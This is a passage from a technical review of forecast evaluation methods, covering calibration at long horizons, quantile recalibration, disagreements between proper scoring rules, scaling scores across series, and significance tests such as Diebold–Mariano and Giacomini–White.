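Both studies found that forecasts were less well calibrated at longer horizons. On the 21 configurations where the 2026 study could compare horizons, average pooled error rose from 0.056 for windows averaging 49 steps to 0.097 for windows averaging 737 steps. Per-step error rose from 0.073 to 0.144.

One cause of overconfidence is the way some models extend their forecasts. A model that can predict only 64 steps at once has to use its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. If it feeds back only the median, the next 64 steps leave out the uncertainty from the first 64. With daily data, for example, it would treat a median forecast of 20 kWh for day 64 as an observed value, even if its forecast for that day gave a wide range.

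Adler and colleagues compared two ways of carrying uncertainty forward over 256 steps. The branching method continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile, while the trajectory method continues it from many random samples. The trajectory method gave better calibration, and so did predicting more steps at once. All the models that fed predictions back were still overconfident. When they used branching and predicted only 16 or 32 steps at a time, their CCE was often above 0.15. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast long windows without feeding predictions back, tended to be better calibrated.

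Michael and colleagues report the most extreme results, from forecasts of second-by-second traffic counts up to 1,800 steps ahead. At the longest horizon, the 80% intervals of TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 covered about 7% and 24% of outcomes, while coverage for TiRex and Chronos-2 was within 6 percentage points of 80%. These results fit the pattern in the larger studies, but the exact figures could be very different on another afternoon, because the dataset covers only about two hours and the procedure yields only two test windows at that horizon.

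### Correcting the quantile levels

Recalibration can improve a model's stated probabilities without retraining it, commonly by relabeling the quantile levels. Only 74% of outcomes fall at or below the narrow forecaster's stated 0.9 quantile, so a user could relabel it as the 0.74 quantile. To get a true 0.9 quantile, the user would use the forecaster's 0.995 quantile, which is 26.4 kWh. This value would not be available from a model that outputs no quantiles above 0.9.

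Relabeling could completely correct any of the four forecasters because each gives the same distribution every day. Real models' errors vary between days, so relabeling corrects them only partly.

The 2026 study fitted one map from stated to corrected levels for each model and dataset. It used the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested the map on the later ones. (Where each series had only one window, it set aside 20% of the series instead.) Across 42 configurations, relabeling with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing map to the observed coverage, reduced the errors by these amounts:

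| Error | Map fitted on the earliest windows | Map fitted on random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 37% | 67% |
| Per-step | 19% | 35% |
| Value-conditioned | 15% | 24% |

Recalibration helped the worst-calibrated models most. It cut pooled error by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, but by only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. In one successful case, the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic rose from 77% to 91%. But per-step error fell in only 62% of all model–dataset pairs, so recalibration is not a safe default unless it is tested on later data.

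The random split gives a more optimistic result, probably because the calibration windows are scattered among the test windows. If a cold spell makes a model's forecasts too low for three weeks, a random split puts some of those weeks in the calibration data and tests the correction on the others. In real use, the user would fit the map before the cold spell happened. The 37% figure is therefore a better guide to what users can expect.

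A single map for all steps also cannot remove errors that differ between steps. At one quantile level, let A be the total excess coverage at the steps that cover too much and B the total shortfall at the steps that cover too little. Summed over steps, the per-step error is A + B and the pooled error is |A − B|, so they differ by twice the smaller of A and B.

Choosing a higher level raises coverage or leaves it unchanged at every step, so the excess remains at least A. Choosing a lower level leaves a shortfall of at least B. Whatever the map, the remaining total is at least the smaller of A and B, which is half the gap. Averaging over steps and levels gives

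per-step error after relabeling ≥ ½ × (per-step error before − pooled error before).

For Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts, this floor is about 0.045. Relabeling actually increased the per-step error on the later windows from 0.105 to 0.117.

The floor averages only about 0.014 across all 14 models, far below the errors that remained. Much of the remaining error probably comes from changes in the data after the calibration period. A single map could in principle eliminate pooled error entirely, but 63% of it remained on the later windows.

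A correction that changes over time may therefore do better. Cho and Matteson divide each recent forecast error by the spread the model predicted, then use these ratios to predict how much to widen or narrow the next interval. A large miss widens the next interval more than a small one. They compared this method with four conformal methods on forecasts from Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. On one dataset, it reduced Chronos's local coverage error over the first four steps from 0.079 to 0.051, while the conformal methods raised it to between 0.096 and 0.109. Even a perfectly calibrated 80% interval would score about 0.04 by chance, so little of the remaining error could be removed.

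### Coverage of the t0 model

Developers have begun to publish coverage results with their models. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested their model t0-alpha on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks. Its 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%. Coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level at each of eleven quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.9.

These figures are not comparable with the average errors of about 0.05 for other models. The 2026 calibration study measured the error on each dataset and then averaged them, whereas these figures were calculated from all the forecasts combined, so errors on different datasets can cancel. When the developers weighted each dataset equally, coverage at levels of 0.2 and above was 0.4 to 2.5 points too low.

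Calibration was much worse in the tails. The model outputs no quantile below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the released software returns the nearest available one when a user requests a more extreme level. As a result, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the requested 0.01 quantile. Extending the distribution with exponential tails reduced this to 1.6% without retraining.

The developers also compared t0-alpha with three other models on 12 of the tasks.

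| Model | Coverage of 80% interval | Outcomes below the 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 79.8% | 9.1% |
| TiRex | 79.4% | 9.9% |
| Toto | 78.3% | 1.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 74.4% | 0.9% |

Chronos-2 had the least accurate 80% intervals but the most accurate 0.01 quantile, which it learns directly in training. A hospital planning for a one-in-a-hundred day might reasonably choose it over TiRex, even though TiRex's central intervals are better calibrated.

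### Intervals from language models

General-purpose language models can also give intervals, but these have been less reliable. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The models could search an archive of earlier news. Their intervals contained the correct answer between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time.

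Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. Coverage also depended on the prompt, with GPT-5.4's intervals covering 75.3% of answers when the prompt specified 90% intervals and 68.2% when it specified no level. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so models released since the test may be better calibrated.

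## Why do the measures rank the same models differently?

The table gives the four forecasters' expected results, with absolute error and CRPS in units of 5 kWh.

| Forecaster | NLL | Absolute error of median | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.419 | 0.798 | 0.564 | 90% |
| Wide | 1.737 | 0.798 | 0.656 | 99.9% |
| Shifted | 1.919 | 1.167 | 0.835 | 73.6% |
| Narrow | 2.226 | 0.798 | 0.610 | 58.9% |

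The ideal forecaster comes first or ties for first on every measure, but the order of the others changes. The narrow forecaster comes last on NLL but beats the wide one on CRPS, where the shifted one comes last. The ideal, wide and narrow forecasters tie on absolute error because all three have a median of 20 kWh. These rankings use expected scores, so a longer test would not remove the disagreements.

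### Too wide or too narrow

The wide forecaster's NLL is at most 0.69 nats worse than the ideal forecaster's on any day, and it is better whenever demand is more than 6.8 kWh from the mean. The narrow forecaster's NLL is at most 0.69 nats better than the ideal forecaster's, but there is no limit to how much worse it can be. If demand is 35 kWh, it is 12.8 nats worse.

The excess CRPS comes from the gap between the forecast CDF and the true one, which is at most 0.16 for both the narrow and wide forecasters. But the wide forecaster's gap extends over twice the range of demand, so its excess CRPS is exactly twice as large (0.092 versus 0.046).

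The same relationship holds for a distribution of any shape. If F is the true CDF, a forecast that is σ times too wide has the CDF F(t/σ). Substituting t = σu gives

∫ (F(t/σ) − F(t))² dt = σ ∫ (F(u) − F(σu))² du.

The left side is the excess CRPS of a forecast σ times too wide, and the integral on the right is the excess for one σ times too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that this excess is always smaller for the forecast that is too narrow. The spherical score, a less common proper score, penalizes the two errors equally.

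### Too narrow or off-center

Halving the spread worsens NLL as much as a bias of about 6.4 kWh would, but it worsens CRPS only as much as a bias of 2.0 kWh. The shifted forecaster's bias of 5 kWh lies between these values, so that forecaster scores better than the narrow one on NLL but worse on CRPS.

Ranking the forecasters by how close their 90% intervals come to 90% coverage gives the same order as NLL only by coincidence. The 50% intervals of the shifted, narrow and wide forecasters cover 33%, 26% and 82% of outcomes, so at that level the shifted forecaster is the closest of the three to 50% and the wide one is the furthest.

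### Why more data does not help

The true distribution gets the best expected NLL and the best expected CRPS, but the two scores penalize departures from it differently. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore say that proper scores will unavoidably rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

They cite Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, who worked out when the choice of score does not matter. All proper scores give two forecasters the same ranking if three conditions hold:

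- One forecaster has all the information that the other has, and more.
- Both use correct models.
- Neither has errors from estimating the model's parameters on limited data.

Under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster gives the true distribution conditional on everything either forecaster knows. No other forecast based on that information can have a better expected score under a proper scoring rule. This is why the forecaster who knew X, the effect of the weather on demand, beat the one who ignored it on both NLL and CRPS.

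If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score. The narrow, wide and shifted forecasters fail the second condition, but scores can rank forecasters differently even when they all make the best use of what they know. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40 kWh. Anna learns each evening whether tomorrow's demand will be above or below 20 kWh. Ben learns tomorrow's demand to within 1 kWh if it will be below 10 kWh, and otherwise learns only that it will be above 10 kWh. Each forecasts a uniform distribution over the values that remain possible.

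| | NLL | CRPS in kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Ben | 2.55 | 3.79 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ben has the better NLL because he is extremely precise on a quarter of days, but Anna has the better CRPS because Ben's range is 30 kWh wide on the other days.

Patton found similar reversals in forecasts of US inflation. On squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat a survey of professional forecasters, which beat a survey of consumers. The ranking changed under other losses that the mean also minimizes but that penalize overprediction or underprediction more heavily. Patton concludes that testers should announce the exact loss they will use, rather than only ask for a mean or a quantile. This is stricter than Gneiting's advice, which allowed testers to do either.

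### How much do rankings change in practice?

Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the leading teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub by both NLL and CRPS. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first on both. But one team was sixth on NLL and second on CRPS, and another was fourth on NLL and eighth on CRPS. Across the top ten, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

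Teams with relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high on NLL as on CRPS, as expected from the running example. The researchers found the same tendency in a retail sales competition. Because the Hub collected only quantiles, its NLL results also depend on how the researchers converted them into densities.

The largest recent comparison, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), tested 51 tabular models on 101 datasets. Tabular models predict a number from the other entries in a row of a table, such as a house's price from its size and location, so the results are only indirect evidence about time-series forecasting. *ScoringBench* ranked the models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, and a lower average is better. The table shows six of the models, with root mean squared error (RMSE) as the measure of point accuracy.

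| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| RealTabPFN 2.5, tuned on squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal prediction | 32.0 | 33.7 | 23.2 |

The same two models lead on all three measures, so the choice of measure mostly affects the order below them. TabPFN v2.6 is 28th on CRPS and 22nd on RMSE, while the model tuned on squared error is 14th on CRPS and 5th on RMSE. Many of the score differences behind these ranks are very small.

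Scores can disagree much more on forecasts of yes-or-no events. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which the rank correlation between the log score and the Brier score was only 0.15. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

In a companion paper from March 2026, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) show how the choice of score determines how heavily rare large errors count relative to frequent small ones. They compared five artificial point forecasts of a curve. One was off by 0.1 everywhere, and another was off by 2 over a fifteenth of the range and perfect elsewhere. They scored each forecast by averaging its absolute errors, each raised to a power β. With β = 0.2, the forecast with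 the rare large error ranked first. With β = 2, which is squared error, it ranked fourth and the forecast with the constant small error ranked first.

Training a model on a score does not guarantee that the model will do best on that score. In the companion paper, a model tuned with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β tested, while models tuned with larger values did not consistently lead when tested at those values. In ScoringBench, the model tuned on the 90% interval score ranked 17th on that score. Testers should therefore choose the evaluation score for its relevance to users, even if developers get better results by training on a different score.

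### Good quantile loss, poor calibration

For time-series models, Adler and colleagues found cases where weighted quantile loss (WQL), the common approximation of the CRPS, disagreed sharply with calibration error.

| Dataset | Model | Median's error (MASE) | WQL | Calibration error (PCE) | Relative interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | ARIMA | 5.96 | 56.3 | 0.141 | 1.97 |
| Blood glucose | TiRex | 5.84 | 56.6 | 0.031 | 0.91 |
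| Daily crime reports | N-BEATS | 0.77 | 37.8 | 0.103 | 0.55 |
| Daily crime reports | TiRex | 0.74 | 39.4 | 0.021 | 0.29 |

ARIMA had the best WQL of the seven models on the glucose data but the worst calibration error, so anyone using WQL to measure calibration would have ranked it first. The researchers point out that WQL often tracks the accuracy of the median. The same is true in the running example, where the nine-level quantile score is 48% worse for the shifted forecaster than for the ideal one, but only 6% worse for the narrow forecaster and 15% worse for the wide one.

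Adler and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that scores like WQL can favor sharpness over calibration, but that cannot explain the glucose result, because ARIMA's intervals were the widest. ARIMA's WQL was surprisingly good. Its intervals were more than twice as wide as TiRex's and its median was slightly less accurate, which should have made its quantile loss clearly worse. N-BEATS's result on the crime data is puzzling for the same reason. One possible explanation is that WQL and MASE divide by different quantities, so they weight the individual series differently. The results show that a good WQL is not evidence of good calibration, but they are weaker evidence of how often the two conflict.

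### The case for each main score

Supporters of NLL value it because it measures closeness to the true distribution, regardless of how the forecast is used. It is also the basis of maximum likelihood, which Waghmare and Ziegel call arguably the foundation of classical statistical inference. It favors wide forecasts, which can be usefully cautious because wide intervals rarely miss.

Critics reply that this caution is wasteful. A utility that prepared for the upper end of the wide forecaster's interval would hold 36.4 kWh of supply per home every day, when 28.2 kWh would be enough on 95% of days. The NLL can also depend heavily on densities far out in the tails, which many current models do not provide.

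The CRPS is the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. It can be computed from quantiles or samples, and it is in the same units as the data. The Brier score measures how well a forecast predicts whether a value, such as demand, will stay below a given threshold. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible thresholds, so it suits a benchmark whose organizers do not know which thresholds matter to users.

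Few users care equally about every part of the distribution, and Landsgesell and colleagues note that the CRPS's equal weighting can be a limitation when risks are lopsided. The CRPS also penalizes overconfidence only lightly, with the narrow forecaster scoring just 8% worse than the ideal one.

Others argue for matching the score to the decision. Suppose a shortage of 1 kWh costs a utility 99 times as much as an unused kWh. Its best plan is the 0.99 quantile, and its expected cost is proportional to the pinball loss at that level. This loss is 0.13 kWh for the ideal forecaster, 0.17 for the shifted one, 0.23 for the wide one and 0.36 for the narrow one. The shifted forecaster has the worst CRPS but is the second-best choice here because its forecasts are too high, and a surplus costs the utility much less than a shortage. The wide forecaster comes second on NLL, the narrow one on CRPS and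 the shifted one on this pinball loss, so each of the three flawed forecasters can come second under some proper score.

A decision-based score may be of little use for a different decision. If an unused kWh cost 99 times as much as a missing one, the shifted forecaster's bias would be in the more expensive direction. Extreme quantiles also take a lot of data to test. A compromise is to weight the quantile levels in the CRPS. ScoringBench includes a version with weight τ² at level τ, which gives the 0.9 quantile 81 times the weight of the 0.1 quantile.

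The matched score is the best choice for a single user with known costs because it measures what that user wants to minimize. A public benchmark serves many users, and Landsgesell and colleagues recommend reporting a range of proper scores. But Patton warns that averaging performance across several measures can hide a model's real advantage on the one that matters. Benchmarks can avoid this by reporting the scores separately and naming the main one in advance.

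### What a pattern of results reveals

Disagreements between measures can help identify what is wrong with a model. In the table, "good" and "poor" describe how a model scores relative to another model on the same outcomes, except for coverage, which is judged against a fixed target.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good absolute error, slightly worse CRPS, much worse NLL, low coverage | Forecasts are too narrow | Whether misses are common on both sides |
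| Good absolute error, worse CRPS and NLL, high coverage | Forecasts are too wide | Whether the PIT histogram has a hump |
| Poor absolute error and CRPS, misses mostly on one side | Forecasts are biased | The average error, keeping its sign |
| Good absolute error, CRPS and coverage, very poor NLL | A few outcomes got almost no density | The NLL of each day |
| Excellent NLL, ordinary CRPS | The density has narrow spikes at repeated values | The NLL with repeated values scored separately |
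| Correct coverage, poor CRPS and NLL | The model ignores useful information | Whether forecasts change with known conditions |
| Good CRPS, poor absolute error | The point forecast is not the median | The absolute error of the 0.5 quantile |

A single day can give a model a very poor NLL even when its other results are good. Suppose a model's forecasts match the ideal forecaster's, except that they give zero probability to demand more than 15 kWh from the mean. Its CRPS and coverage are almost perfect, but in a test of 1,000 days it has a 93% chance of an infinite NLL.

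Low coverage can result from either bias or overconfidence. If the model provides a mean and standard deviation, the tester can tell them apart by dividing each error by the forecast standard deviation, then calculating the average and variance of these scaled errors. A correct forecast gives an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The narrow and wide forecasters both have an average of 0, but their variances are 4 and 0.25. The shifted forecaster has the correct variance but an average of −1, because outcomes tend to fall below its mean.

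Testers can also check whether a model ignores information about risk by measuring how much its predicted standard deviation varies from case to case. ScoringBench reports this as "dispersion". A value near zero is a bad sign if some days are harder to predict than others, as with the calm and volatile days in the earlier example. If all days are equally hard to predict, a good model should have a dispersion near zero.

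On the glucose data, ARIMA had the second most accurate median of the seven models, but its intervals covered far too many outcomes. This suggests keeping its median and narrowing its intervals, then testing the correction on later data.

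## How are scores combined across series, and when is a difference real?

A benchmark has to turn scores on hundreds or thousands of series into one ranking. The CRPS and pinball loss are in the units of the data, so the series that vary most dominate a plain average. Suppose a test covers 100 homes, whose demand has a standard deviation of 5 kWh, and one factory with a standard deviation of 2,000 kWh. Model A forecasts the true distribution for every home but one twice as wide for the factory. Model B does the reverse. Compared with forecasting the true distributions, A's errors add 183 kWh to the CRPS on the factory, and B's add a total of 46 kWh across the homes. B therefore has the better plain average, even though it is worse on 100 of the 101 series.

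That is the right result for a utility that pays the same for every missing kWh. A developer who wants to know which model forecasts well in general should first divide each score by a measure of the series' scale.

### Scaling factors

The table shows three common factors, with their values for the home in the running example.

| Scaling factor | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of a naive forecast on the training data | 5.64 kWh | Close to zero if the series barely changes |
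| Mean of the training data | 20 kWh | Misleading if the series has a trend |
| Score of the training data's own distribution on the training data | 2.82 kWh for the CRPS | Close to zero if the series barely changes |

The choice of factor affects how much each series counts. If the tester divided by the mean, a second home with the same standard deviation but a mean of 40 kWh would count half as much as the first. The two homes would count equally under the other two factors.

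In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) divide each series' pinball loss by the first factor, using a seasonal naive forecast, before averaging. The more common weighted quantile loss adds up the losses across series before dividing, so series with large values still dominate within a dataset.

Dividing errors by a scaling factor close to zero can make one series dominate the average. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a nearly constant series of Danish hydropower data raised the mean MASE of a group of 47 electricity series to about a million for two neural models.

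A proper score stays proper when it is divided by a number fixed before the test. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) points out that it generally stops being proper if the divisor is a baseline's score on the test outcomes. Dividing by the baseline's score gives extra weight to series whose test period happened to be calm, because their denominators are small, and this can favor forecasts that are too narrow.

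### Why the log score needs no scaling

If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, and a normal forecast has standard deviation s and a mean that is wrong by m, its excess NLL is

ln(s/σ) + (σ² + m²)/(2s²) − ½.

This depends only on the ratios s/σ and m/σ, so a forecast twice as wide as it should be loses 0.318 nats whether the series is for a home or a factory. In the example above, model A loses 0.318 nats in total and model B loses 31.8, so A scores better without any scaling.

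Bolin and Wallin call this property local scale invariance. Suppose a forecast's center is wrong by tσr₁ and its spread by tσr₂, where σ is the true spread and t is small. For the usual scores, the expected penalty is approximately t² times a factor that depends on r₁ and r₂. A score is locally scale invariant if this factor does not depend on the true center or on σ. Bolin and Wallin prove that the log score has this property. For the CRPS and absolute error, the factor grows in proportion to σ, and for squared error it grows in proportion to σ².

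The difference also matters within a single series, where dividing by one constant cannot help. In the earlier example of calm and volatile days, the same relative error costs ten times as much CRPS on a volatile day. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS to avoid this. Written so that lower is better, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. By itself it would reward forecasters for overstating their uncertainty, and the logarithm offsets that. The score is strictly proper, and testers can compute it from samples.

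Bolin and Wallin do not recommend scale invariance for every purpose. For counts of disease cases by county, for example, a scale-invariant score would remove the extra weight that counties with more people get.

### Ranks, win rates and ratios

Many benchmarks avoid choosing a scaling factor. Some rank the models on each series or dataset and average the ranks. Shchur and colleagues report two other summaries. The win rate is the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the model's error divided by a baseline's error. With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the same skill score, with a baseline that repeats the last observed value.

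The main argument for ranks is that they limit how much one bad series can affect the combined result. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, the rank-based conclusion for the electricity group was the same with and without the hydropower series.

The argument against ranks is that a worse model can win more often. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, drew 100,000 test sets from N(0,1). On each one they compared the true model with a wrong model whose standard deviation was 0.85. Every series had the same scale, so they could average the scores directly. The true model had the better mean score every time, but it did not always have the better mean rank. The table gives the true model's mean rank. With two models, a value above 1.5 means that the wrong model had the better mean rank.

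| Points per series | CRPS | Pinball loss at 0.9 | Pinball loss at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| 28 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.37 |

At the 0.99 level with four points per series, the wrong model ranked first on 91% of the test sets (a mean rank of 1.09), even though its expected loss is 8% higher.

The true 0.99 quantile is 2.33 and the wrong model's is 1.98. When an outcome is below 1.98, the wrong model's pinball loss is lower by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035. When an outcome is above 2.33, its loss is higher by 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.35. All four outcomes in a test set fall below 1.98 with probability 0.976⁴, or about 91%, and the wrong model wins every such test set. On the other 9%, its loss is higher on average, by about 16 times the margin by which it wins the 91%. The mean score takes the size of these differences into account, while the mean rank only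 counts which model won each test set.

The scores are skewed. A model wins on more than half the series when the median score difference favors it, but a proper score guarantees only that the true model has the best mean score. Corani and colleagues measured the skewness of the true model's scores on single outcomes. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and they call anything above 5 extreme. The skewness was 1.0 for pinball loss at the median, 1.9 for the CRPS, 4.1 for pinball loss at the 0.9 quantile and 18.3 at the 0.99 quantile.

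Longer test periods solve the problem, because an average over many points is less skewed. The problem appeared in a simulation with 100,000 series, so adding more series does not solve it.

Other ways of summarizing the scores also favored the wrong model. The median score did so at the 0.9 and 0.99 levels with four points per series, and still did at 0.99 with 28 points. Ratios of the two models' scores favored the wrong model on all three measures, including the CRPS, with four points, but the right one with 28 or more.

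Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in the Walmart sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, described earlier. They modeled the sales counts with the Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, and with the negative binomial, which allows more variation and so gives sales spikes a higher probability. At the 0.975 level, the Poisson had the better mean rank on short test sets and the negative binomial on longer ones. At 0.995, the Poisson had the better mean rank even with all 28 test days. The negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at both levels, for every test length and with all three scaling factors.

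Nobody knows the true distribution of Walmart sales, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation. But the negative binomial's mean rank kept improving as the test grew, which is what the simulation would predict for the better model. The two methods agreed under CRPS.

The problem should be smaller for *fev-bench*. Its win rates compare errors averaged over whole tasks, most of which have many outcomes, and its quantile levels range only from 0.1 to 0.9. For extreme quantiles on short series, the mean scaled score is the better choice. Corani and colleagues suggest checking it with at least two scaling factors. Testers should also decide in advance how to handle nearly constant series.

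### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a well-chosen average contains sampling error. The standard test for comparing two models, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, uses the difference between their scores at each point:

dₜ = S(A, yₜ) − S(B, yₜ).

Taking differences removes much of the noise, since a hard day usually raises both models' losses. If the average difference over n points is d̄, the test statistic is

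DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n), where ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The sum ω² is the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between nearby points. If the two models have the same expected score, DM approximately follows N(0,1) in a long test, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose the average gap is 0.02, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, and there are 1,000 points. If the points are independent, the standard error is 0.3/√1000 = 0.0095 and DM is 2.1, which is significant. If correlation reduces the effective sample size to 149, the standard error is 0.025 and DM is only 0.8. Equally good models would then show a gap at least this large about 42% of the time. With that much correlation, a gap of 0.02 would need about 5,800 points to reach significance.

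The tester has to estimate ω² from the data, which is difficult for forecasts several steps ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the standard estimate is often negative in small samples, leaving no usable statistic. Estimates that give less weight to covariances at longer lags, such as Newey–West, avoid negative values.

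The test assumes that the differences have a stable mean and a finite variance, and that their correlation fades quickly enough with distance. The mean can shift if the data change halfway through the test period. With NLL, the variance can be infinite if a model gives almost no density to some outcomes.

### The Giacomini–White version

Two models can be equally accurate on average even though one is predictably better under certain conditions. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that nothing known at forecast time helps predict which model will score better:

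E[dₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = 0.

The tester picks q variables known at forecast time, such as a constant and the season, and puts them in a vector hₜ. Under the null hypothesis, the products zₜ₊₁ = hₜdₜ₊₁ average zero. For one-step forecasts the statistic is

n z̄ᵀ Ω⁻¹ z̄,

where z̄ is the average product and Ω is the average of zzᵀ. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 5.99 for two variables. Forecasts several steps ahead also need covariance terms in Ω.

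Suppose model A's score is better by 0.05 on 500 cold days and worse by 0.05 on 500 warm days, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each season. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero. If hₜ contains a constant and a variable equal to 1 on cold days and −1 on warm days, the Giacomini–White statistic is 27. Using A on cold days and B on warm days would improve the average score by 0.025 over either model alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Giacomini and White (2003) generalize this by regressing past differences on hₜ and choosing the model with the lower predicted loss. They warn that the test may miss a pattern if hₜ leaves out the relevant variable, and that irrelevant variables reduce its power.

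Their test also compares whole forecasting methods, including how each model estimates its parameters and how much past data it uses. A simple model that is slightly wrong can forecast better than a correct one with many poorly estimated parameters.

Both tests depend on how often the models are refitted. McCracken (2019), in another paper titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compared a forecast of zero with the average of a fixed training sample. He chose the true mean so that the two methods would be equally accurate on average over all possible training samples. But any one sample gives an estimate that is somewhat better or worse than usual, and that estimate is used at every test point. The differences therefore stay correlated however far apart the test points are, so a long enough test always rejects equal accuracy.

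That result is misleading for comparing methods. It is less of a problem for choosing between two finished models, such as pretrained ones, because the user will get those models with the errors in their parameters.

If the model is refitted on a rolling window, the correlation eventually fades, but it can last almost as long as the window. In McCracken's simulations with rolling windows, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected equal accuracy 3% to 9% of the time for one-step-ahead forecasts and up to 20% of the time at longer horizons.

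### Tests with many series

The Diebold–Mariano test compares forecasts over time within one series. Researchers often pool the errors from many series, which can make almost any difference significant. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared methods for forecasting monthly sales on their company's marketplace. No method was significantly better than the company's own on total sales, with 126 errors, but 19 of 24 methods were significantly better on 1,887 individual customers, with 66,068 errors.

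The larger sample is only part of the explanation. The company's method also did worse on individual customers, where it ranked 23rd of 25, than on total sales, where it ranked 2nd of 19. Adding up customers' sales cancels many of the fluctuations that distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Pooling also ignores that one event can affect many customers in the same month. To check this, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences across all customers in each month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better. With smaller gaps, this check could change the result.

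The significance test should use the same score as the ranking. In the study, LightGBM had a lower mean scaled error than the company's method, but a significantly higher absolute error when the researchers pooled all customers.

With a million independent points and the same standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of 0.0006 would be significant, although it is only 0.1% of the ideal forecaster's CRPS. Testers should therefore report the gap's size and confidence interval, and decide beforehand what size would matter. Corani and colleagues suggest Bayesian tests that treat two methods as equivalent when the difference between them is small enough.

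### How finely can a leaderboard rank models?

For a claim about new kinds of data, the number of independent datasets matters more than the number of data points. *fev-bench* resamples its 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recalculates each comparison and reports the middle 95% of the results. This interval shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of tasks, but the resampling treats tasks from related sources as independent.

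Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, allowed for that dependence when they calculated each leaderboard's resolution, the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. They counted only 28 datasets behind GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations. In September 2026, GIFT-Eval's resolution was 6.8 places in average rank, while the median gap between neighbors in the top ten was 0.91. Detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the nine neighboring pairs differed significantly.

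On four other leaderboards built from public data, the resolution was 3.6 to 19 times the median gap. On BOOM, which has 2,554 series, the researchers could separate all nine neighboring pairs if they treated every series as independent, but only five when they grouped the series into 23 domains.

Average ranks and win rates also depend on which other models are in the comparison. In October 2026, the second- and third-ranked models on *fev-bench* swapped places when an unrelated model was added, although neither had changed. Across four leaderboards, Sikder and Pillutla found 43 such reversals among top-ten pairs. A geometric mean of each model's own scaled errors avoids this, but a few datasets can dominate it. In 28 of the 45 pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten, one dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance of the difference between the two models.

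No significance test accounts for differences in how people run the models. When Sikder and Pillutla shortened the history given to TimesFM-2.5 and Toto to 512 steps, both models' errors rose by about 15%, which is more than the 11.8% spread across the top ten of GIFT-Eval.

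## What happens when the quantile is chosen after seeing the test results?

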